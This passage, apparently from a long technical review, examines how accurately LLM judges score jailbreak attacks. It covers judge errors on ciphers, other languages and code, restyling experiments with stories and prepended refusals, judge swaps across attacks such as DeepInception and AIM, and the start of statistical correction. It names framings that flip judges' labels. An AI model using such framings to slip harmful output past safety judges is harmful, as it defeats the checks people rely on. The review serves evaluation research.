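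|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese prompts, first model | 400 | 90% | 0 | 40 | −10 points |
| *SARSteer* | 500 | 91% | 43 | 3 | +8 points |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 270 | 87% | 10 | 26 | −6 points |

The judges and the definitions of harm differ, so the table can't show that language caused the differences. The judges in the first two rows made different kinds of error. In *SARSteer*, every false alarm was a response that opened with a clear refusal and went on to harmless related material, such as the reasons why the request was dangerous. That judge gave too little weight to the refusal, whereas the judge in the joint exercise often gave too much weight to a warning. One judge could therefore overestimate the danger of a target model that explains its refusals at length, while another could underestimate the danger of a model that adds warnings to harmful answers.

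Both papers claim more than their counts support. *SARSteer* concludes that its defence works better than the measured improvement suggests, because the judge overstates the ASR. That follows only if the judge overstates it more with the defence than without it. This is plausible for a defence that produces more explained refusals, but the pooled counts don't establish it. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* calls its ASRs lower bounds because misses outnumber false alarms. That is reasonable for the whole sample, but the ten false alarms could be concentrated in one language or tense. The paper also gives a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 3.7%, both as shares of all 270 responses. The usual definitions divide misses by harmful responses and false alarms by harmless ones, which gives about 13% for each.

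### How often multilingual studies check the judge

Many multilingual studies provide much less evidence about their judges than these do. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that use a language model to evaluate text in multilingual or low-resource settings. Twenty-three compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one language, two checked only whether the judge was consistent with itself, and eight did not check it at all.

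The figure of 23 is generous because it includes papers that checked the judge only in English. One of them built a judge of dialogue coherence for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. Three of the four papers on safety or toxicity had no check, a worse rate than among the other papers. Four papers are too few to estimate how often safety studies skip this check, and the review searched only a collection of computational linguistics papers, while many jailbreak studies appear elsewhere.

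The review also describes direct evidence that judges vary by language. Fu and Liu tested the consistency of judges across 25 languages and found an average kappa of only about 0.3. Hada and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to give higher scores when humans disagreed, most of all in lower-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts. These studies cover general tasks such as summarisation, so they don't measure errors in judging harm. But if the same tendency affects a rubric that rates how specific and convincing a harmful answer is, it would raise the ASR in those languages.

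### Ciphers

*GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) reports a rare human check of a judge's accuracy for each cipher. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered requests in various encodings, a program decoded the answers, and GPT-4 judged the decoded text. The table shows the judge's accuracy on requests about crime. A dash means the target model produced almost no readable answers.

| Format of the response | GPT-3.5 as target | GPT-4 as target |
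|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 100% | 100% |
| English in ASCII codes | 79.2% | 98.0% |
| English in a Caesar cipher | – | 100% |
| English in Morse code | – | 100% |
| Plain Chinese | 100% | 100% |
| Chinese in UTF codes | 88.5% | 98.0% |
| Chinese in Unicode codes | 91.7% | 98.0% |

The judge did well on nearly everything from GPT-4 but worse on encoded answers from GPT-3.5, probably because GPT-3.5 was worse at using the encodings, which made its decoded answers harder to interpret. The judge's lowest score was 79.2% (19 of 24 labels correct), with a 95% interval of about 60% to 91%. A gap as large as the one between the two models on ASCII answers would arise by chance only about 1% of the time, though it is the largest gap in the table.

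Yuan and colleagues do not report how many of these errors went in each direction. They print one example of each kind: a vague offer of help that the judge wrongly accepted and a warning about hacking that it wrongly flagged.

The accuracy figures also seem to leave out the hardest responses. Human annotators sampled 50 answers for each format and found that only 24 of GPT-3.5's ASCII answers were natural and relevant. In every setting, the published percentages are consistent with dividing by the number of such answers, so the check apparently excluded the garbled ones. But the paper's harmful rates include all responses, and the judge's error on the garbled ones is unknown.

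Even so, the main comparison probably ranks the two models correctly. In ASCII, the judge marked 37.2% of GPT-3.5's responses and 68.3% of GPT-4's as harmful. Its known error rates, 5 in 50 for GPT-3.5 and 1 in 50 for GPT-4, add up to 12 percentage points, well below the 31-point gap. Any mistakes on garbled text would mostly be harmless GPT-3.5 responses marked as harmful, so correcting them would widen the gap. The comparison between the two Chinese encodings on GPT-3.5 is much less certain, because the gap is 12.6 points and the known errors also add up to 12, before allowing for sampling error.

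These target models are old, and newer ones probably garble fewer of their answers. SORRY-Bench has a larger set of human labels. Six of its researchers labelled 7,040 responses, half of them to altered requests. Four of the 20 alterations are ciphers and five are translations. If the labels are spread evenly, each alteration has about 176, enough for a rough estimate of each judge's error by format. But the main results pool the altered and unaltered requests, giving a kappa of 0.81 for the judge that Xie and colleagues trained and used, 0.53 for HarmBench's classifier and 0.37 for a list of refusal phrases.

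Xie and colleagues' results on target models suggest how badly a phrase list could fail on ciphers. Mistral 7B complied with 67% of the unaltered requests but at most 2% of the encrypted ones, which most models often answered with nonsense. A phrase list counts nonsense as a success, so it could show a sharp rise in the ASR even though compliance had fallen almost to zero. GPT-4o, by contrast, complied more often under two of the four ciphers. A phrase list could therefore make a model that can't read the cipher look more dangerous than one that can read it and sometimes complies.

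### Code

None of the human-labelled audits discussed so far reports a judge's error on code separately. Mu's evaluation includes requests disguised as code but pools them with other attacks, and SORRY-Bench's alterations don't include a programming format. So these audits don't show whether judges are more or less accurate on programs than on prose.

Judges may make different errors on code. A model asked for a keylogger might write a program with convincing function names and comments but leave out the part that records keystrokes. A judge that relies on the names could wrongly flag the program as harmful. Other attacks split harmful instructions between variables that the program joins when it runs. A judge that reads the code without working out what it prints could miss those instructions.

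Running the program first, as BabyBLUE does for some requests, would help with both problems. But a harmful program can also fail because the test machine lacks a library or has the wrong operating system. If success requires working code, the judge would then record the attack as failed.

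## Experiments that change only the style of a response

An audit can show that a judge makes more mistakes on role-play than on plain answers, but it can't show why, because the two sets of responses usually differ in several ways. They may answer different requests, one attack may draw out vaguer answers, and one set may contain more harmful responses. A restyling experiment removes these differences. The researcher changes the presentation of a response, keeps its content, and gives both versions to the same judge. Both versions should get the same label, so if the labels differ, one is wrong and the style is the likely cause.

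### Bullet points, news and stories

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four judges this way in *Know Thy Judge*. They took 100 human-labelled responses, half of them harmful, from the public benchmark JailbreakBench. A language model rewrote each response as a bulleted list, a news report and a story, with instructions to keep the same keywords and information. People then labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels. Their labels matched the original labels on every bulleted list and story, and on 99 of the 100 news reports.

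The table gives each judge's false negative rate, followed by its false positive rate. ShieldGemma is a safety classifier from Google.

| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's Llama classifier | 12% / 22% | 14% / 16% | 24% / 20% | 36% / 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% / 10% | 48% / 10% | 52% / 8% | 70% / 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% / 12% | 2% / 12% | 4% / 16% | 2% / 18% |
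| WildGuard | 2% / 12% | 2% / 10% | 2% / 10% | 12% / 6% |

Bullet points made little difference, but three of the four judges missed more harmful responses when the responses were written as stories. Llama Guard 3 instead raised more false alarms.

Each percentage is based on only 50 responses. HarmBench's classifier went from 6 misses (12%) to 18 (36%) when the responses were rewritten as stories. An exact paired test gives a p-value between 0.0005 and 0.02, depending on how many of the original 6 it also missed as stories, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Llama Guard's change is only three extra false alarms, which could easily be due to chance.

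Half of the responses behind each cell of the next table are harmful, so the true success rate is always 50%, and the expected ASR is the average of the judge's TPR and FPR.

| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's Llama classifier | 55% | 51% | 48% | 39% |
| ShieldGemma | 30% | 31% | 28% | 17% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 54% | 55% | 56% | 58% |
| WildGuard | 55% | 54% | 54% | 47% |

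The original format and the story have the same content. A tester who used HarmBench's classifier would conclude that the original format was 16 points more dangerous, but one who used Llama Guard would conclude that the story was 4 points more dangerous.

WildGuard's accuracy fell only from 93% to 91%, but its ASR fell by 8 points because it missed five more harmful responses and raised three fewer false alarms.

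Differences of this size can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Suppose a role-play attack succeeds on 50% of requests and a plain attack on 40%, and the error rates in the first table apply. With HarmBench's classifier, the measured success rates would be 39% for the role-play attack and 48% for the plain one. With Llama Guard, they would be 58% and 46%, which is the correct order.

When few responses are harmful, false positives affect the reported rate more than misses do. If 5% were truly harmful, HarmBench's classifier would flag about 25% of responses in the original format and 16.5% of those written as stories. Extra misses account for only about one point of that drop, and a lower false positive rate accounts for the rest. That lower rate is uncertain because it reflects just four fewer false positives among 50 harmless responses.

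These style changes were neutral. Text written to mislead a judge can cause many more errors, and in one test by Eiras and colleagues it made a judge miss every harmful response.

### Adding text instead of rewriting it

Rewriting may change more than the style. The human labels are binary, so a response could lose some of its useful detail and still count as harmful. In Eiras and colleagues' published example, the story is also much more ornate than the original. Some of the extra misses could therefore come from vaguer content or greater length.

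In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) avoid the first problem by adding a fixed passage before or after the response without changing a character of the response itself. Their study is the closest follow-up with newer judges, though it doesn't repeat the story format. They used 300 harmful responses and 300 refusals from JailbreakBench, nine added passages and eight judges. They also scored the same text repeatedly, because a judge's verdict on identical input can vary even at the most consistent setting.

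Passages that changed only the tone, such as disclaimers and moral reflections, had small effects. On average they reversed 2.1% of the correct labels from GPT-4o-mini, 1.7% of those from Llama Guard 4, and at most 0.6% of those from any other language-model judge.

The effects were larger when the passage also made a claim. A refusal placed in front of an unchanged harmful answer reversed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" labels, compared with 0.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A preface that presented the answer as course material reversed 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's correct labels. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b never changed more than 1.2% of its labels, which is less than it changed when rejudging identical text. A judge can therefore be robust to all nine passages, but not every purpose-built safety classifier is.

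An opening refusal leaves the full harmful answer in place, so the label should stay the same under a definition based on content. The judge in the multilingual joint exercise made a similar mistake on ordinary responses that began with a warning. It's debatable whether adding a refusal changes only the style, since it also presents the response as declining the request.

A caveat can also make a judge stricter. When Zhou and colleagues added a moralising ending, Llama Guard 4 correctly flagged 16 harmful responses that it had missed before, and it missed no new ones. Its TPR rose by about 5 points with the moralising ending but fell by 11 with the course preface. So even for a single judge, a tester would need to know which kind of caveat a target model adds.

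The effect also varied between target models. The opening refusal reversed GPT-4o-mini's label on 39% of Vicuna's harmful responses and 26% of Llama 2's, but on only 8% of those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If all four models opened their harmful answers this way, the judge's errors would make Vicuna look much safer than GPT-4. Differences in topic may explain part of this variation. Nearly half of the labels on disinformation and sexual content changed, but none of the 17 on malware did. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a framing sentence blends into prose more easily than into code.

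The researchers could not confirm that any passage changed the ranking of the four models. Most judges flagged at least 93% of each model's responses in the harmful set, so the models' scores were too close to rank reliably even before the researchers added the passages.

Human annotators reviewed 100 of the changed labels and confirmed 90 as judge errors, although about half of the 100 came from a simple keyword rule. In the other ten cases, the benchmark had wrongly recorded a refusal. The annotators found usable harmful content in these, typically in a role-play response that only appeared to refuse.

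### Whether better instructions solve the problem

Zhou and colleagues nearly eliminated the largest effect they found by giving the judge, GPT-4o-mini, a shorter rubric with instructions to ignore tone and framing and look only for specific, usable harmful content. Its rate of reversed labels fell from 19.9% to 1.7%. The original rubric already included a warning that a refusal followed by operational detail is unsafe, but that warning wasn't enough to prevent the reversals.

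This result is encouraging, but it comes from one model and a small set of passages. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested 13 judges and found that they broadly kept applying their own definition of unsafe even when the instructions gave a different one. The two findings don't conflict, since ignoring an apology may be easier than adopting a new definition of harm. A tester who writes a new rubric should still repeat the restyling test with it rather than assume the judge will follow it.

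### Paraphrases and unusual styles

A judge's label can also change when a paraphrase doesn't obviously change the style. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, paraphrased responses and scored them with six guard models, which are classifiers built to filter unsafe text. At least one paraphrase changed the label for fewer than 1% of the responses that a guard model had confidently labeled safe, but for 36% to 75% of those it had confidently labeled unsafe.

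Rewriting responses in four exaggerated styles, including legalese and pirate talk, also changed the labels of 6% to 49% of the confidently safe responses. This resembles Llama Guard's extra false alarms on stories and suggests that unusual language alone can cause some judges to flag safe responses.

These percentages overstate how often a single paraphrase changes a label, because the chance of at least one change grows with the number of paraphrases. The small language model that checked whether the paraphrases kept their meaning was also not very reliable. On a standard test of sentence similarity, only 64% of the pairs it accepted had been rated very similar by people.

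The responses came from a collection about hateful language, where wording can be part of the harm. In one published pair, a formal statement that people must return to their national jurisdictions becomes a demand that they go back to their own country. A judge may be right to score the second version more harshly. The same reasoning does not apply to a response that contains a keylogger, because the code works the same way whatever the tone of the text around it.

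*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer judges on ten rewrites of each of 300 responses, mostly advice on subjects such as finance. The rewrites varied the tone, hedging, order and length. Each judge gave two versions of the same response the same safety label 78% to 99% of the time.

The high agreement rates are weaker evidence of consistency than they appear. GPT-4o-mini's labels agreed across versions of the same response 98.9% of the time, but its chance-corrected agreement was only 0.13 because it labeled almost everything safe. These figures imply that when it flagged one version of a response, it would flag another version only about 14% of the time.

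Some of these changes may also be justified, because hedged financial advice can be safer than a confident recommendation. The study has no human labels to settle this, and it doesn't cover harmful instructions. The target model mostly refused violent and criminal requests, so Vishnubhotla and colleagues did not restyle its responses to them.

### Apologies in pairwise comparisons

Some of the most striking results on style come from a different task, pairwise comparison, in which the judge picks the better or safer of two responses without deciding whether either is harmful.

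Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 judges to compare responses with copies that added an opening apology. The correct answer was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic copy almost every time, with a net preference of 97 points (the copy's share of wins minus its share of losses). GPT-4o-mini's net preference was 76 points. Cohere's Command R preferred the original responses, at −49 points, while the larger Command R Plus was nearly neutral.

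The effect was smaller when the judges compared responses from two different models. Adding an apology to every response from one model raised its win rate by up to 15 points, or lowered it by 8 with Command R. Making responses wordier shifted the win rate by less than 2.5 points. Judges that agreed more with people were not necessarily more robust. A panel of three judges, chosen partly because some of their biases were opposed, did better than most single judges but was still sensitive to apologies.

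A judge can have a net preference of 97 points for apologetic harmful answers and still label all of them harmful. For example, a judge might rate the harm in a response at 90 out of 100 without an apology and 88 with one. It would choose the apologetic version in every comparison, but with a cut-off of 50 it would label both versions harmful.

GPT-4o-mini, which appears in both studies, is a rough real example. Its net preference for the apologetic copy was 76 points, but an opening refusal reversed only 19.9% of its harm labels, or 1.7% with the better rubric. The two studies used different added texts and responses, so these figures aren't directly comparable, but they show why pairwise results can't substitute for false negative rates.

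Results on general answer quality are even less direct evidence about safety labels. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) studied judges that compare chatbot answers on a popular benchmark. Rewriting one model's answers in a sarcastic tone cut its score by 96%, while changing an important fact in each answer cut it by only 13%. The two changes are hard to compare, though, because the sarcastic rewrite affected the whole text rather than a single fact.

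Feuer and colleagues also asked the judges to rate several qualities separately. Style scores had a 0.999 correlation with overall scores, compared with 0.73 for safety scores. But most of the models had nearly the same safety score, so safety could have little effect on the ranking. These results make style effects in safety testing more plausible, but they don't show how many harmful responses a judge would miss.

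### Restyled text and real role-play

A restyled story is made from a finished answer, but in a real role-play attack the target model writes in character from the beginning, which can change the content as well as the style. The model may leave out steps, stop at a dramatic moment or answer a different question. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) reports that current attacks add a lot of irrelevant text to responses and often pull them away from the original request. Restyling deliberately holds the amount of irrelevant text and the relevance to the request fixed, so it measures only part of the error a judge would make on real role-play.

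The part of the judge's error that restyling experiments don't measure could even run in the opposite direction. In the experiment by Eiras and colleagues, HarmBench's classifier missed more harmful responses when they were rewritten as stories and also raised fewer false alarms, so stories looked safer. But a failed role-play full of empty promises is different from a harmless answer rewritten as a story, and a judge may mistake it for a success, which would raise the ASR. A tester therefore can't tell from restyling results alone whether role-play attacks look too strong or too weak overall.

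Judges seem to struggle with real role-play responses. Tan, Hu and Lee (2026), in *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, showed models short comic strips and asked them to complete the story in character. People labelled 2,869 of the responses. Judges were reasonably reliable on clearly harmful responses but did badly on sensitive material with a benign purpose, where their majority vote had an FPR of 23% and an FNR of 42%. Judges also disagree about real fiction-style responses. In *Voices Across Registers*, Luo, Shi and colleagues (2026) got success rates from about 53% to 69% depending on the judge. Neither result isolates style, because the responses also differ from plain answers in content.

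To get closer to an answer, a researcher could run the experiment in reverse by rewriting real role-play responses as plain prose, without adding or removing information, and having people label both versions. Judge errors that disappeared in the plain version would be due to style, and those that remained would point to the content. The passage extraction that Huang and colleagues tested is similar, but it removes irrelevant content along with the style, so it can't separate their effects.

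## Scoring the same responses with different judges

In a judge swap, the tester saves the target models' responses and scores them with two different judges. A restyling experiment instead keeps the same judge and changes the text. Because a swap needs no human labels, it is one of the cheapest ways to check a comparison.

### What a judge swap can prove

Suppose two judges apply the same definition of success, and each judge has the same TPR and FPR on groups A and B, though these rates may differ between judges. As shown earlier, each judge's expected gap is then the true gap multiplied by its own J (J₁ or J₂), so both expected gaps put the groups in the right order if J₁ and J₂ are positive. If the judges rank the groups in opposite orders, and both gaps are too large to be chance, then either at least one judge has differential error or is worse than chance, or the judges are measuring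 different things.

Some of the random variation in scores comes from the judge's inconsistency. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of general answer quality, found that a judge reversed its ranking of two nearly tied models in 4 of 10 identical reruns.

A difference in level proves much less. One judge can report 60% and 50% where another reports 20% and 15%, and both can have non-differential error. But there is a stricter test than looking for reversals. Under the same assumptions, the two judges' expected ASRs in any group satisfy

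ASR₂ = FPR₂ + (J₂ / J₁) × (ASR₁ − FPR₁)

so the groups should fall on a rising straight line when one judge's ASRs are plotted against the other's. In particular, two groups that tie under one judge should tie under the other. If they clearly don't, the error is differential or the definitions differ, even if no pair changes places.

Disagreement also sets a minimum on the judges' errors. If there is one correct label for each response and two judges give different labels, exactly one of them is wrong. Writing D for the share of responses on which they disagree,

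e₁ + e₂ ≥ D ≥ |ASR₁ − ASR₂|

so at least one judge is wrong on at least half of D. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) uses similar reasoning to warn a tester, without any reference labels, that one or both judges have fallen below a chosen accuracy.

Disagreement between two judges doesn't show which one is wrong. As Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, it shows only that they can't both be perfect, and complete agreement is even less informative because the judges could have any accuracy.

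### Eight attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues report some of the largest reversals. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using the same 50 requests on each model, for a total of 150 cases per attack. They scored the responses with a list of refusal phrases, a classifier trained on human preferences between answers, and Qwen3-30B applying the StrongREJECT rubric.

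| Attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN (genetic search) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| In-context examples | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

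The low-resource-language attack ranks first under the phrase list and the classifier but last under Qwen3. On Llama 2 alone, the phrase list counts 46 successes out of 50 for low-resource languages and 24 for DeepInception, while Qwen3 counts 1 and 15, respectively. Under each judge, a gap this large between the two attacks would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

The phrase list and Qwen3 must also disagree on at least 93.3% of the low-resource-language cases. By any single definition of success, at least one of them would be wrong on nearly half of those cases. The phrase list could still be accurate by its own standard, because it tests for refusal, while the StrongREJECT rubric tests for useful help.

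The classifier is easier to fault. The 31 echoes described earlier came from a review of the 50 Vicuna responses chosen for it. The classifier counted 40 of the 50 (80%) as successes. Only 19 responses were not echoes, so at least 21 of those successes were echoes, which are false alarms under any definition of success that requires an attempt to answer. The review doesn't show that Qwen3's figure is right, since Qwen3 may have missed harmful answers among the other 19 responses.

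For DeepInception, the classifier found no successes and Qwen3 found 56. The classifier may miss harm in fiction, as HarmBench's classifier did when Eiras and colleagues rewrote answers as stories. Qwen3 may also score responses too high, because the rubric calls for the higher rating in uncertain cases. Persuasive prompts raise another concern, since the same Qwen3 model wrote them. It gave the maximum score to Vicuna's best response for each of the 50 requests. Without reference labels, there is no way to tell how much each explanation contributes.

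The choice of cut-off explains little. Qwen3's average scores are close to its success rates for nearly every attack and model, so most scores were near 0 or 1. Moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.6, for example, would probably change few labels.

These comparisons change more than the judge, because some attacks produced several responses per request and the rule for handling them differed by judge. The phrase list counted a success if any response passed, and Qwen3's highest score was used. The classifier scored only one response, chosen by a separate model that may have passed over a harmful one. DeepInception and GCG avoid this problem because each produced one final response. GCG leads by 21 points under the classifier, while DeepInception leads by 11 under Qwen3, but the second gap is only about two standard errors, even before allowing for the repeated use of the same 50 requests.

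Vicuna was the most vulnerable target model overall under all three judges (87%, 28% and 47%), followed by Qwen3 8B and then Llama 2. The clear reversals were therefore in the order of the attacks. Within PAIR, Llama 2 had the highest rate under the classifier (60%) and the lowest under the Qwen3 judge (8%), but this is weak evidence of a reversal between models because there were only 50 requests per model.

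In a follow-up, Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each request 100 times without any attack. The share of requests with at least one success was 100% when scored by the phrase list, 80% by the classifier and 50% by Qwen3. An informal manual review put the share at about 42%. This gives some support to Qwen3's scores on plain requests, although one author made the estimate without written criteria. It doesn't show how well Qwen3 judges fiction or persuasion.

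### Four judges on 49 models

A larger comparison, *PANDAGUARD* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), does find reversals between target models. It tested 49 models on 100 requests and scored the outputs with a list of refusal phrases and three prompted judges (GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B). The three prompted judges had the same instructions to rate each response from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success.

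GPT-4o ranked Qwen3 8B as the 44th safest of the 49 models, with an average attack success rate of 15%, and the much smaller Qwen2.5 0.5B as the 15th, with 5%. The phrase list ranked Qwen3 8B 4th, with 28%, and Qwen2.5 0.5B last, with 67%. The smaller model probably often neither refuses nor gives a useful answer. If so, the phrase list counts those responses as successful attacks because they contain no refusal, while GPT-4o counts them as failures because they don't help with the harmful request.

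That explanation can't account for disagreements among the three prompted judges, which had the same written definition. The next table gives average success rates for five of the attacks. TAP has a language model explore a branching set of prompts and drop the weak ones, AIM is the Machiavellian persona described earlier, and the past-tense attack rewords a request to do something as a question about how people used to do it.

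| Attack | Refusal phrases | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher | 77% | 3% | 8% | 2% |
| Past tense | 71% | 13% | 2% | 1% |
| TAP | 59% | 7% | 3% | 4% |
| Random search | 51% | 24% | 19% | 9% |
| AIM | 34% | 15% | 11% | 13% |

The past-tense attack appears nearly twice as effective as TAP when GPT-4o judges the responses, but TAP appears about four times as effective as the past-tense attack when Llama judges them. Chance is an unlikely explanation because each figure averages thousands of responses, although there are only 100 distinct requests. If the written instructions define success, at least one judge has differential error. One judge may accept a historical account as a complete answer while the other doesn't, in which case the instructions failed to settle what counts as complete. This reversal is stronger evidence of unequal error than those involving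 phrase lists, but without human labels we can't tell which judge made the mistakes.

Fiction divides the judges here too. For DeepInception on Qwen3 8B, GPT-4o reports a 28% success rate, Qwen2.5 reports 5% and Llama reports 1%.

The rankings also give a rough check on whether judges favour models from their own family. The Qwen2.5 judge ranks all seven Qwen3 models as safer than either of the other two prompted judges does, but it ranks all seven Qwen2.5 models, which are more closely related to it, as less safe. A general preference for familiar text would not produce this pattern.

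Shen and colleagues report kappas of only about 0.41 to 0.45 between the prompted judges. These values understate the judges' agreement because the judges differ in strictness. On average, GPT-4o flagged about 8% of responses as successful attacks and Llama flagged about 3%. Even if GPT-4o had flagged every response that Llama flagged, their kappa could not have exceeded about 0.5.

### Checking disagreements against labels

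Reference labels can show which judge is wrong when judges disagree. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, ran four judges on 596 human-labelled responses from the HarmBench collection that Liu and colleagues had split by target model. The true success rate was 45%. Gao reports precision and recall (another name for TPR), and the FPRs and ASRs in the table follow from those figures.

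| Judge | TPR | Precision | FPR | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's Llama classifier | 97% | 84% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 65% | 81% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17% | 94% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6% | 89% | 1% | 3% |

The same responses have an attack success rate (ASR) of 53% or 3%, depending on the judge. The three prompted judges have similar precision, but their recall ranges from 0.06 to 0.65. A tester who checked only precision might choose Qwen2.5 7B, which misses more than four-fifths of the harmful responses.

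The judges could differ this much in level without any of them reversing a ranking. If their errors were non-differential, all four would preserve the true order, but a real gap of 20 points between two models would shrink to about 16 points with HarmBench's classifier and 1 point with Qwen2.5 3B. With 500 responses per model, chance alone would make Qwen2.5 3B put the two models in the wrong order about one time in seven. Gao pools the responses from all models and attacks, so the figures can't show whether the errors were differential.

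They also don't show that prompted judges generally have low recall. The three models are small, and Gao didn't tune their short instructions. Mu's version of the StrongREJECT judge, which ran on a larger model, caught 89% of the harmful responses in one set. HarmBench's classifier also has an advantage on this collection, as noted earlier.

*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) examines disagreement between judges attack by attack. It studies Garak, an open-source scanner that runs many kinds of attack on a model and reports a success rate for each. Most of Garak's built-in judges are simple rules. The paper compares these judges with Grok 4.1, prompted with a general rubric, on about 23,000 responses from three target models.

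The two sets of judges disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six of them. If both sets were meant to measure the same thing, at least one must have been wrong on over a quarter of the responses in each of those six categories. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% to 97% across categories, so a scanner's success rates are more reliable for some attacks than for others.

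To find out which judge was wrong, Erez and colleagues used a third model, GPT-5.2, as the reference. By that standard, Garak's judges were right 72% of the time and Grok was right 89% of the time. Grok's accuracy ranged from 60% on attacks that raise controversial topics to 100% on two other categories. Garak's judges did better than Grok in four of the 22 categories, so replacing every rule with a prompted model would make some of the scanner's results worse.

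The reference is another judge, GPT-5.2. It agreed with 93% of 200 labels made by the paper's first author, but 4 of its 14 mistakes were false alarms on attacks that use encoded text. If the labels were spread evenly over the 25 categories, each category had eight, so GPT-5.2 may have been wrong on about half of the encoded-text responses. The figures for encoding attacks are therefore much less certain than the overall agreement suggests.

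Erez and colleagues also conclude that the uncertainty from the judge depends mainly on the attack and hardly on the target model. But they appear to have calculated one accuracy per attack, pooled over the three models, and used it to draw the same error bar for each model. The bars would then match even if the judge were far less accurate on one model than on another.

Newer judges disagree too. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) gave five judges from different companies 6,840 responses that an earlier scorer had flagged as successful attacks on three Anthropic models. GPT-6 Astra Pro called 66.5% of them harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash called only 20.0% harmful. Gemini disagreed with each of the other judges on 41% to 47% of the responses, so at least one judge in each of those pairs was wrong on at least a fifth of them. Disagreement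 over a full test would be lower, because a full test would also include responses the earlier scorer had not flagged.

Franco counts a success only when four of the five judges agree. In practice, this usually requires all four judges other than Gemini to agree. The paper argues that using the same panel for every target model preserves the gaps between models. Like the shared-judge defence discussed earlier, this argument assumes that the panel's error rates are the same for every model.

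### Changing only the instructions

A tester can also keep the judge model and change its instructions. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of one rubric and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 apply each to the same responses from six models. All 12 defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the requested behaviour, yet DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Rewording the rubric without changing the judge's role or the steps it followed accounted for up to 20 points of difference.

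DeepSeek was the least safe model under every version, and the models that changed places had similar rates. But the straight-line test reveals a problem that may not show in the rankings. GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 tied at 3.9% under one version, but under another GPT-4.1 had 5.2% and Kimi had 17.7%. Sampling error in the tie is probably too small to explain that gap, so the change in wording seems to have affected the judge's labels for Kimi much more than those for GPT-4.1.

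The rate changed most for requests for copyrighted text, by up to 39.6 points, and by no more than 5.4 points in any other category. Zhang suggests that people could reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected work is harmful, and some of the differences may arise because the rubric left that question open. Without human labels, it is uncertain whether any version was more accurate than the others.

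Judges given the same instructions can also fill gaps in them differently. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that their judges gave fairly similar safety ratings to responses about violence, but Claude Haiku rated most advice in regulated fields such as finance as unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give it. Replacing Haiku with another judge would therefore change the results more for a target model that gives such advice freely than for one that declines.

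### Swaps that preserve the order

Switching judges often leaves a study's conclusions unchanged. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), a study of harmful requests in Bengali, rescored all 15,822 of its responses with a second judge. The overall ASR was 53.6% with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge and 50.0% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the two judges' rankings of the target models had a correlation of 0.981. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), which tests how well models understand physical risks, found that switching judges moved no score by more than 1.5 points. One of its two alternative judges changed the order of three models, but their original scores were within 1.9 points of each other.

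Judges can also agree on the direction of an effect but disagree on its size. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of a guardrail, four judges rescored the same responses to code attacks in two test conditions. All four found more successful attacks in the same condition, but the success rates they reported differed because some judges counted a working program with the harmful part left out as a success and others did not.

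These results show that the ranking doesn't depend on a quirk of a single judge. The Bengali study goes further and concludes that its findings are not an artefact of the judge model. That doesn't follow if both judges make the same mistakes, as the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* often did.

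## Correcting the comparison with human labels

Switching judges can show that a ranking depends on the choice of judge, but without reference labels it can't show what the ranking should be. Labelling every response by hand would make the judge unnecessary, so testers who correct for judge error usually label a few hundred responses and use them to adjust the judge's rate on the rest. Two statistical methods do this, and both can fail badly if the tester measures the judge's errors on one group and uses them to correct results for another.

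### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It is the earlier formula for the expected ASR, solved for the true rate:

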